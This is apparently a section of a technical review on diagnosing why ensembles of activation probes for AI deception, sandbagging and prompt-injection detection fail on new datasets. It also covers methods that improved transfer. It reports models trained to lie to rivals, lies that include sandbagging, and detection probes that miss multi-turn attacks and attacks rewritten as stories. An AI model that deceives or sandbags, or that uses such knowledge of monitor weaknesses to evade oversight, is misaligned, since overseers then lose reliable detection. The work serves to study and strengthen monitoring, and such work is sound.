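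## How can one find out why an ensemble failed to transfer?

An ensemble can fail on a new dataset because its old threshold no longer fits, its members learned the wrong direction, some members rank the classes backwards, or all of them now make the same mistakes. These causes leave different patterns in the scores, so a few tests can tell them apart. The tests use labels from the new dataset, so a team that uses the results to repair its ensemble needs another held-out dataset to check whether the repair worked.

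### Compare AUROC with the detection rate

An ensemble can fail on a new dataset because its old threshold no longer fits or because its scores no longer rank the examples correctly. One can tell which by calculating the AUROC, the detection rate at the old threshold, and the detection rate at a threshold reset on honest examples from the new dataset.

- If the AUROC holds and the new threshold restores the detection rate, the scores have only shifted.
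- If the AUROC has fallen, the ensemble has lost some of its ranking, and a new threshold cannot restore that.
- If the AUROC holds but the detection rate stays low, some honest statements now outscore many lies. David and colleagues saw this after adding typos to prompts. The AUROC fell by only 0.55 points, but detection at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points, and resetting the threshold could not recover the loss.

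*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, checks the threshold separately. It applies the old threshold to harmless prompts from a second source and compares the share flagged with the intended share.

A shifted threshold and a lost ranking can occur together. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes that judge whether a request about a photograph is safe. They set each threshold to flag 5% of safe requests, but when they moved probes from the benchmark MSSBench to another, VSCBench, the same thresholds flagged 55.0% to 79.5%. Resetting the thresholds brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but across both directions of transfer the probes then detected only 6.4% to 14.4% of unsafe requests. Even thresholds chosen with the test labels detected at most 14.8%,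 because the AUROCs had fallen to between 0.48 and 0.67.

A high false positive rate does not by itself show that the threshold is at fault, because weak ranking can also cause it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a difference-of-means probe for rule violations on eleven held-out sources and got a mean AUROC of 0.728. They conclude that the direction transfers and the threshold does not, because the false positive rate at 95% detection reached 77% to 94% with a threshold from other domains. But under the earlier model with normal noise, a probe with an AUROC of 0.728 must flag about 78% of compliant cases to catch 95% of violations, no matter which data are used to set the threshold, so weak ranking could explain much of the problem.

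Resetting a threshold requires no labelled lies, but many honest examples. With 100 of them, a threshold set to flag 1% of honest statements depends on a single statement. With 1,000, about ten score above it, give or take three. The right threshold also differs between sources. In Fomin's held-out tests, the best threshold ranged from a probability of 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on Jayavibhav.

### Train a probe on the new dataset

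A low AUROC on the new dataset can mean that the ensemble combines the activations wrongly, or that no linear probe could separate the classes. A target-trained probe, which is trained on one part of the new dataset and tested on the rest, distinguishes the two. It should use the same layers and pooling as the ensemble's members.

Transfer often fails because a probe's direction doesn't suit the new dataset. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts whether a model's answers are correct. Its activation probes lost 0.299 AUROC when they were trained on another dataset instead of the target. Yoo and Skapars' role-play probe had the same problem on sandbagging.

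A target-trained probe can also score well for the wrong reasons. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.98 for theirs, but the same photograph could appear in both the training and test data. In MSSBench, 58.5% of the records shared a photograph, and looking up each file's length in bytes was enough to recover every held-out label. On new photographs, target-trained probes detected 29.9% to 41.3% of unsafe requests. They still beat the transferred probes, so the conclusion holds, but the gap is much smaller than the highest AUROCs suggest.

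A low target-trained score is harder to interpret. There may be too few labels, or the signal may be at another layer or token. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds that one can't determine from raw probe scores whether the model represents the property less well on shifted data or the data contain less information about it. One check is to ask people to label the same texts. If they can't separate the lies from the honest statements either, a different probe is unlikely to help.

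Fitting a logistic regression to the members' scores can also help show why an ensemble failed. Suppose a target-trained probe reaches 0.90. If the regression on the six scores reaches 0.88, the members' scores contain the signal and the ensemble weights them badly. If it reaches only 0.60, none of the members captures the relevant direction, and reweighting them will not help.

The labels may also mean something different in the new dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that, on long answers, the apparent transfer of correctness probes depended heavily on how answers were judged correct. Using a language model to judge answers in both training and testing gave much better transfer than using AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. To check this, a team can relabel a sample of the new dataset using the training dataset's definition and score the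 ensemble again.

### Score every member on every dataset

The ensemble's AUROC does not show which members failed. The next table gives invented scores for three probes trained on role-play, using the earlier model with a noise correlation of 0.4. A full transfer matrix has rows like these for each training dataset.

| | Role-play | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.871 | 0.760 | 0.336 |
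| Layer 16 | 0.871 | 0.760 | 0.336 |
| Layer 24 | 0.871 | 0.286 | 0.389 |
| Ensemble | 0.928 | 0.643 | 0.313 |

On role-play, the three members look the same. On insider trading, the layer 24 probe inverts and lowers the ensemble's score below those of the other two members. Averaging only those two would give 0.801. On sandbagging, every member inverts, so dropping members cannot fix the ensemble, which does worse than any of them.

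Sometimes an ensemble performs worse than nearly all its members even though few of them invert their predictions. One member's scores may be so much larger on the new text that they dominate the average. You can check for this without labels by comparing the spread of each member's scores on the old and new data.

An inversion can also come from the way researchers split the data. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request. When their split put one request in the training set and the other in the test set, probes that saw only the photograph scored between 0.11 and 0.29. A probe that has learned a photograph's label from one request gets the other wrong, because the two requests have opposite labels. Keeping both requests on the same side of the split gives such a probe the expected chance score of 0.5.

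### Measure whether the members' errors agree

If each member does about as well as before but the ensemble no longer improves on them, their errors may have become more alike. To check, one can calculate the correlation between each pair of members' scores, separately for lies and for honest statements, and average the results. One can then compare the average on the training source with the average on the new dataset, using examples that no member was trained on.

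Calculating the correlation over both classes together would hide the rise in noise correlation. Suppose that on familiar data the members have a signal of 0.8 and a noise correlation of 0.4. Over equal numbers of lies and honest statements, their scores correlate at 0.63, partly because they all vary with the label. On a new dataset, the signal falls to 0.2 and the noise correlation rises to 0.6. The overall correlation barely changes, to 0.62, because the weaker signal lowers it about as much as the higher noise correlation raises it. With six members, the lift on the new dataset is 2.4 points, but it would have been 4.4 if the noise correlation had stayed at 0.4.

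Estimating the correlation between two members takes a fair number of examples. With 50 lies, a correlation of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a rise to 0.6 could be due to chance. Averaging over pairs of members reduces this error less than one might expect, because all the pairs share the same 50 lies.

If the correlation has risen, the next step is to find what the members share. To test answer length, for example, one can regress it out of each member's scores and recalculate the correlation. If the correlation drops back, length is a likely source of the shared errors. The same test works for the number of turns, the presence of a tool call, or any other measurable feature.

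### Test whether the probes identify the dataset

Fomin's classifier, which identifies the dataset each prompt came from, was right for 96.6% of prompts when it used features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% when it used raw activations. Guessing at random among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

Fomin tested whether the malicious-prompt probe uses the same information by comparing it with the 16 directions that best separate the datasets. About 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weights lay in those directions, against 0.4% for random ones. Removing the 16 directions from the activations lowered average held-out accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack,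 and deleting them removes some information about both.

Another method, coefficient retention, looks for individual features that matter only because of one dataset. Fomin fits the probe on all the datasets, refits it with each one left out, and calculates for each feature

r = min over held-out datasets of (new weight / full weight)

A feature with r near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative r means the weight depends on one dataset. Here is an invented example with two features of a deception probe.

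| Training data | Reply contradicts an earlier statement | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Without role-play | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Without insider trading | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Without sandbagging | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| r | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The contradiction feature keeps at least 90% of its weight. The format feature's weight changes sign without the sandbagging dataset, so it was positive only because of that dataset.

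Fomin applied this to the 50 sparse features with the largest weights and flagged those with r below 0.5, which were 14 features for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 for Gemma-3-27B. The flagged share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Removing the 14 flagged features barely changed the mean held-out AUROC on the datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and he does not claim that the flagged features cause the loss on new datasets. Retention can suggest what a probe may have learned, but there is little reason to expect that deleting the flagged features will improve transfer.

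Retention has two further weaknesses. When a dataset is removed, weight can shift between correlated features even if the probe's scores hardly change. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a penalty that sets most weights to zero selects arbitrarily among correlated features. Fomin's penalty tends to spread weight among them, which makes the problem milder. Retention also cannot detect a shortcut that all the training datasets share.

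### Change the text and see whether the score follows

A classifier given only the words provides a baseline for how much the wording reveals. In Sadhu and colleagues' leave-one-out test, a classifier that uses only word frequencies had the same mean AUROC as the probe, 0.728, but the two differed widely on individual datasets. On a collection of regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-frequency classifier 0.523. On legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and the word-frequency classifier 0.865, so the wording there contained a usable signal that the probe did not capture.

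A more direct test is to delete the part of the input that should decide the label. Sadhu and colleagues' probe is supposed to judge whether a case breaks a stated rule. When they removed the rule and refitted the probe, its AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Zhang and colleagues replaced their photographs with a plain grey image. On the paired requests, a probe reached 0.9645 with the grey image and 0.9390 with the photographs.

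Researchers can rule out such shortcuts by crossing rules with scenarios. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each rule and each scenario appears once in a violation and once in a compliant case. Neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label, and predicting from word frequencies scores exactly 0.500. The team's existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe trained on the crossed data reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the task can be solved.

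The same design would suit the insider-trading dataset. One could pair each of two traders, one who used a tip and one who did not, with both the statements "I used inside information" and "I did not", so that each statement is a lie once and the truth once.

*Probing the Probes* (2026) compares each probe with another deliberately trained to detect features that merely accompany the target concept. To test a lie-detection ensemble this way, one could train a probe to separate long honest statements from short ones. If this probe's scores correlate strongly with the ensemble's within each class, the ensemble probably responds to length.

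Changing a prompt's style without changing its label tests whether the probe reacts to something irrelevant. David and colleagues added typos that averaged 3.3 character edits per prompt, mostly near the end. At every depth they checked, a typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, and the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Typos near the end of a prompt are therefore likely to disturb all the probes that use the last token at once, even if those probes come from different layers.

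Probes that pool tokens differently react differently to the same edit. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss in detection from 12.0 percentage points to 0.9. But when every second word contained a typo, that probe lost 4.5 points, the last-token probe lost 6.9, and a neural probe that averages over all tokens lost 16.8. A team should test several kinds of edit before deciding that a new member has made the ensemble robust.

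### When two properties match throughout the training data

Some failures can't be detected from the training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls it perfect aliasing when two labels always agree in the training data. A probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either the truth or the prescribed answer.

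Let t be +1 or −1 for the true bit and a be +1 or −1 for the prescribed answer. Consider two probes:

probe A = 1.0t + 0.2a

probe B = 0.2t + 1.0a

With an ally, a equals t, so both probes give 1.2t. No test on ally trials can distinguish them, even if it uses new examples. With a rival, a equals −t. Probe A then gives 0.8t and probe B gives −0.8t, so probe A ranks every rival trial correctly and probe B ranks every one backwards.

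Jayabahu found such inversions in real models. Three training runs rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals, and the resulting models always lied to them. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the inversion did not mean that the models had lost or hidden the true bit.

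The second group of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may just detect a copy of it. Aliasing also does not always cause an inversion. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

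Refitting a probe for every condition can create an apparent failure in the same way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions to deceive rivals, trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction, and kept it frozen for the other 14 instructions. Jayabahu also refitted a probe for each of those 14. On rival trials, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

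Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes' directions. Both probes had been right on every new ally trial, so those results gave no reason to prefer either. Someone who saw only the refitted probe's score might have concluded that the instruction made the model hide the truth.

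A frozen probe can also fail. One trained on both kinds of trial fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, while refitted probes reached 1.000 in the deeper layers. Jayabahu recommends reporting the frozen and refitted probes' scores side by side.

In the models whose ally-trained probes inverted at the last layer, probes from earlier layers ranked rival trials perfectly. An ensemble that averages over layers could therefore mix correct and inverted probes, and one could not tell them apart by testing on ally trials.

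The depth at which a probe starts to work is another clue. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could detect a stated bit by layer 4, but it stayed at chance through layer 16 when the model had to infer the bit. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports AUROCs above 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers. It treats this as a possible sign that the probes detect the system prompt, and excludes the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer.

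### What an added member could cure

Adding a probe to an ensemble can help when the existing probes fail in ways that the new one does not. If one of three probes gives reversed scores on the new dataset, or if typos disturb every last-token probe, a probe with different training data or pooling can reduce the error in the average. A probe from another layer can also add a signal that the current layers lack, provided that a probe trained on the target dataset can detect that signal in the added layer.

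Perfect aliasing can be fixed in principle, but adding one good member may not be enough. Suppose five members are copies of probe B, and a new member, whose training also included rival trials, detects only t. The average still weights a more than t, so it stays inverted. It takes five such new members to correct the ensemble. Retraining all the members on both kinds of trial is simpler.

If every probe in an ensemble learns the same shortcut from the training data, adding more probes trained on that data cannot remove it. Adding more labels from the same source may not help either. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of probes on tissue images, measured how well predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies on data from another source. When AUROC on that data was below 0.85, adding training labels made the match worse in 86% to 88% of cases, compared with 1% when AUROC was above 0.95. This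 is an association and may not hold for language models.

If the new dataset defines "deceptive" differently, adding a probe can correct for the change only if that probe is trained on the new definition. Correcting a shifted threshold requires honest examples from the new source rather than another probe. If neither people nor probes trained on the new dataset can separate the classes, the dataset may not contain enough information for any ensemble to do so.

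| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC holds and a new threshold restores detection | The scores have shifted | Check the new threshold's false positive rate on further honest examples |
| AUROC holds but detection stays low | Some honest statements score very high | Read those statements and look for a common feature |
| AUROC is low and a target-trained probe does well | Wrong direction or wrong weights | Fit a regression to the members' scores |
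| AUROC and the target-trained score are both low | Wrong layer or pooling, too few labels, or too little information | Try other layers and tokens, and ask people to label a sample |
| Some members invert | Members rely on different features | Check the split, then test the ensemble without them on another dataset |
| All members invert | A shared shortcut has reversed, or two labels matched in training | Train on examples where the two labels differ |
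| Members hold up but the lift disappears | Members now share their errors | Compare correlations within each class, then control for length and format |
| The ensemble does worse than nearly all its members | One member's scores dominate | Compare the spread of each member's scores on old and new data |
| Word frequencies do as well as the probe | The probe may depend on wording | Test on crossed examples |

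## What has made probes transfer better, and does an ensemble still add anything?

Probes have transferred better when researchers varied the style of the training text, changed how the probe pools tokens, restricted it to a few directions, or added an instruction to the prompt. The gains in AUROC on unfamiliar data range from less than one point to about 17 points. The main results come from single probes, so they do not show whether an ensemble would add anything. One of the changes also makes probes from different datasets more alike, which might reduce the benefit of combining them.

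### More varied training data

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang and academic prose. The ordinary probes were trained only on plain answers. The augmented probes were also trained on answers in four of the styles, and the other four styles were used for testing.

| Unseen style | 4B model, ordinary | 4B model, augmented | 27B model, ordinary | 27B model, augmented |
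|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the Shakespearean and sarcastic styles, because the ordinary probes already did well on the other two. The augmented probes had more training examples, so some of the gain could come from the number of examples rather than their variety.

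The paper describes a larger recovery for the 27B model, from chance to 0.983. In an earlier test, the ordinary probe averaged 0.485 on these four styles, but that test used layer 27 and the table uses layer 34. If the layer explains the difference between the two ordinary probes, as the paper states, then changing the layer added 44 points and the added styles contributed only six. An ensemble over layers could have included both. The paper recommends ensembles, but its main experiments do not test one.

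A new style is also a smaller change than a new dataset. In every style, a system prompt still told the model to deceive, so an augmented probe may simply detect that instruction more reliably. The paper describes this as the more likely explanation. It did not test the augmented probes on its other deception datasets, where ordinary probes had failed.

Variety did not help when the test involved new types of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models told in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and false explanations of their own reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether the assistant in a transcript had lied. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so these detectors are not probes.

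The detectors were trained on half of the lie types. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the original model. Most of the improvement on the training types came within the first 400 examples. Combining more datasets did not improve transfer.

Transfer worked best between lies that looked alike. For example, detectors trained on a model's false claims that it could not handle ASCII text also caught deliberately bad chess moves. Noisy labels may explain some of the failures elsewhere, since about a quarter of the labels changed when OpenAI's GPT-5 checked them.

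The two results are compatible. When every style contains both honest and deceptive answers, style cannot predict the label, so adding styles makes a probe less likely to rely on it. Adding another type of lie does not have the same effect if each type has its own cue, because a detector can learn all of those cues and still have none that works on the next type. It is uncertain whether linear probes would respond to more lie types the way fine-tuned models do.

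### Training data and probe design together

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study by Google DeepMind, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Very long prompts were one difficulty, because a short request could sit among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. If 100 tokens of an attack each score +5 and 900,000 other tokens each score −1, the average score is −0.999, so a probe that averages over all tokens misses the attack.

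One of the new designs computes an attention-weighted average within a moving window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The next table compares it with older designs. In the weighted error, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Probe | Long prompts in training | Weighted test error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
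| Linear, plain average | No | 6.18% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Attention | No | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention | Yes | 2.38% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Attention in moving windows | No | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

For long prompts, either training on long examples or using a better probe design nearly eliminated missed attacks, but training on long examples required 22 times the resources. The researchers chose the moving-window design after seeing test results, so its measured advantage may be slightly too large.

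The paper concludes that broad transfer requires both a suitable probe design and varied data. Even so, the moving-window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

Choosing the best of 100 random seeds for each design lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the plain linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points. The main results do not compare averaging the 100 probes with choosing the best one, so they don't show whether an ensemble would do better. For the linear design, the average would still miss attacks in long prompts, because every probe dilutes their signal in the same way.

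The study did combine a probe with a very different classifier. A cascade used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the other prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone. The uncertainty is large, and the researchers chose the best operating points using the test data. The result still suggests that a second classifier can help if its errors differ from the probe's.

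### Fewer directions

A probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples can fit accidental patterns in many ways. Yoo and Skapars still trained their probe on role-play data, but let it use only selected principal components of the role-play activations.

They selected components from the top 100 in two ways. One was a greedy search that added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. They scored the result on other examples from that dataset. This is an upper bound on transfer because the selection used that dataset's labels.

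The second method used no data from the test datasets. For each component, a language model compared the eight highest-scoring role-play responses with the eight lowest-scoring ones, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in each of two runs.

| Test dataset | All directions | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with test labels |
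|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The method without test labels closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse than the greedy search on both datasets, so using fewer directions is not enough by itself. The experiments cover one language model and one training dataset.

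A component can separate the classes on the new dataset and still be a bad choice for a probe trained on a different one. When Yoo and Skapars selected components by the weights of a probe trained on the target dataset, the probe they then trained on role-play fell below chance on sandbagging. The selected components contained the signal, but the weights learned from role-play were wrong for sandbagging.

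In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derived their directions from characters played by the model instead of from a deception dataset. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then averaged the activations for each character into one vector and used the leading principal components of these vectors as the probe's inputs.

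They trained and tested probes on five deception datasets, and used a separate set of characters to do the same on five sycophancy datasets. On new datasets, most scores were higher than an ordinary probe's, especially where the ordinary probe had scored poorly. Some scores on familiar data were lower. The text doesn't state the average gain. The sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 examples each, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of at least 0.08.

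The components do not depend on test labels, but the choice of characters might. Mahadik and Skapars explored several families of characters but do not explain how they compared them. If they compared scores on the ten datasets, those datasets are no longer strictly held out.

Neither paper reports an ensemble. If every member used the same 19 components, averaging could reduce the noise from having few training examples, but it could not recover a signal that selecting those components had removed. Combining a persona probe with an ordinary one would be more informative, because they seem to do well on different datasets.

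### An instruction before the activation is taken

David and Fomin left the training data unchanged and added a short instruction after the user's message. The most specific version told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe used the activation at the end of the instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so it could not affect the model's answer.

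The table gives the change in mean AUROC, in points, over nine held-out datasets.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped even when the labels were just A and B. Meaningful labels mattered more for detection at a 1% false positive rate. On Llama, they raised the detection rate by 19.6 percentage points, while A and B lowered it by 8.4 points. AUROC rose most on datasets where the probe had been weak, and probes that pool over many tokens showed similar gains.

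On Gemma, the instruction also made the direction from benign to malicious activations more similar across datasets. David and Fomin computed this direction for each source of attacks. Without an instruction, the directions were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.18, and adding a classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90. On Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well between sources.

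More similar directions help a single probe but could make averaging less useful. Suppose six probes, each trained on a different dataset, have a signal of 0.6 and a noise correlation of 0.2, and the instruction raises both to 0.9.

| | One member | Ensemble of six | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.802 | 0.929 | +12.7 |
| With the instruction | 0.898 | 0.908 | +1.0 |

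With these invented values, the instruction improves every member but makes the ensemble worse. Real probes may behave differently, because the similarity of two directions does not determine how strongly their errors correlate.

Giving each member a different instruction could preserve some variety. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully raised the AUROC on Deepset from 80.0% to 88.7% but lowered it on Mosscap from 82.8% to 63.4%. The A-or-B instruction improved both. David and Fomin do not combine probes that use different instructions, so we don't know how much the probes' errors would cancel.

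### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven methods meant to make a classifier depend less on the dataset its examples come from. The next table shows how much each method changed LODO performance in percentage points, apparently of accuracy. Fomin tested the last method on Gemma-3-27B and the others on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the features so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
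| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the fixes came close to closing the gap between cross-validation and LODO, which was 8.4 points of AUROC for Llama. The first fix was also unstable. It raised the score on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin found no settings that reliably improved the score, but the tuning was not exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

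Even the 0.7-point gain may be overstated. Fomin used coefficient retention to identify the suspected shortcuts. Unless he recalculated retention without the test dataset in every round, the test labels influenced which features he removed.

The overlap between the directions that identify a dataset and those that identify an attack may explain why these fixes do so little.

Fomin does not report an ensemble of the altered probes, but a fix that performs poorly on average across datasets could still produce a probe that is useful in an ensemble. Removing the 16 directions helped greatly on LLMail and hurt greatly on InjecAgent, so the original and altered probes fail on different datasets. Averaging their scores would help only if the probe that is right also tends to have the more extreme score.

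### Making members differ in useful ways

The most direct way to make ensemble members differ is to train them on different datasets, but they can then disagree because some of them are wrong. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a role-play probe on the 4B model had an AUROC of 0.854 on MASK, a dataset in which the model contradicts its own beliefs, while a probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.215. If the two probes' scores were equally noisy and had a correlation of 0.4, averaging them would give an AUROC of only about 0.56.

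Training the probes separately also gives each one less data, so a fair baseline is one probe trained on all the datasets together. If lies are long in one dataset and short in another, a probe trained on both is less likely to use length. Two separate probes would each learn to use length, in opposite directions, and the effect would have to be canceled by averaging their outputs.

Another approach trains ensemble members to disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn proposed it for neural networks in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). All members must fit the labelled training data, but training also rewards them for giving different predictions on unlabelled data from the new source, so they tend to learn different explanations of the same labels.

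Suppose every lie in the training data is long and every honest statement is short. In an ensemble of two probes, one learns length and the other learns content. Each probe scores an example +1 or −1. The new dataset has equal numbers of long lies, short lies, long honest statements and short honest statements.

| Method | AUROC on the new dataset |
|---|---|
| Length member | 0.500 |
| Content member | 1.000 |
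| Average of the two | 0.875 |

Averaging the two members is better than picking one at random, which would give 0.75 on average, but worse than picking the content member. The unlabelled examples show where the members disagree, but not which one is right. The training labels can't be used to choose between them either, because both members fit those labels perfectly.

A few labels from the new dataset can show which member to trust. The useful examples are those where the members disagree, because exactly one member must be right. If an imperfect content member is right on 80% of these, it will be right on most of a sample of nine 98% of the time. Once these labels are used, the dataset is no longer held-out, and the score measures adaptation with a few labels instead of transfer without any.

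### The comparison that would measure an ensemble's contribution

To find out what an ensemble adds, a team needs to score a single probe and an ensemble, each with and without the change, on the same held-out datasets. The scores here are invented.

| | Single probe | Ensemble | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.75 | 0.79 | +4 |
| With the change | 0.85 | 0.86 | +1 |

Comparing only the first and last scores would show a gain of 11 points, but the change alone accounts for 10 of them. The ensemble adds the other point, and a team would have to decide whether that is worth the extra members. The team should also report the gain from the change and the gain from the ensemble for each dataset.

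All four versions need the same training datasets and the same amount of tuning, with choices based on nested LODO. The single probe should also have access to everything the ensemble members use. If the members train on different styles, it should train on all of those styles, and if they use different components, it should take all of those components as inputs.

Jiao and Anderson made this kind of comparison on familiar data and found that fine-tuning the language models reduced the ensemble's gain. Repeating the test with each benchmark held out in turn would show whether the remaining gain transfers to new datasets.
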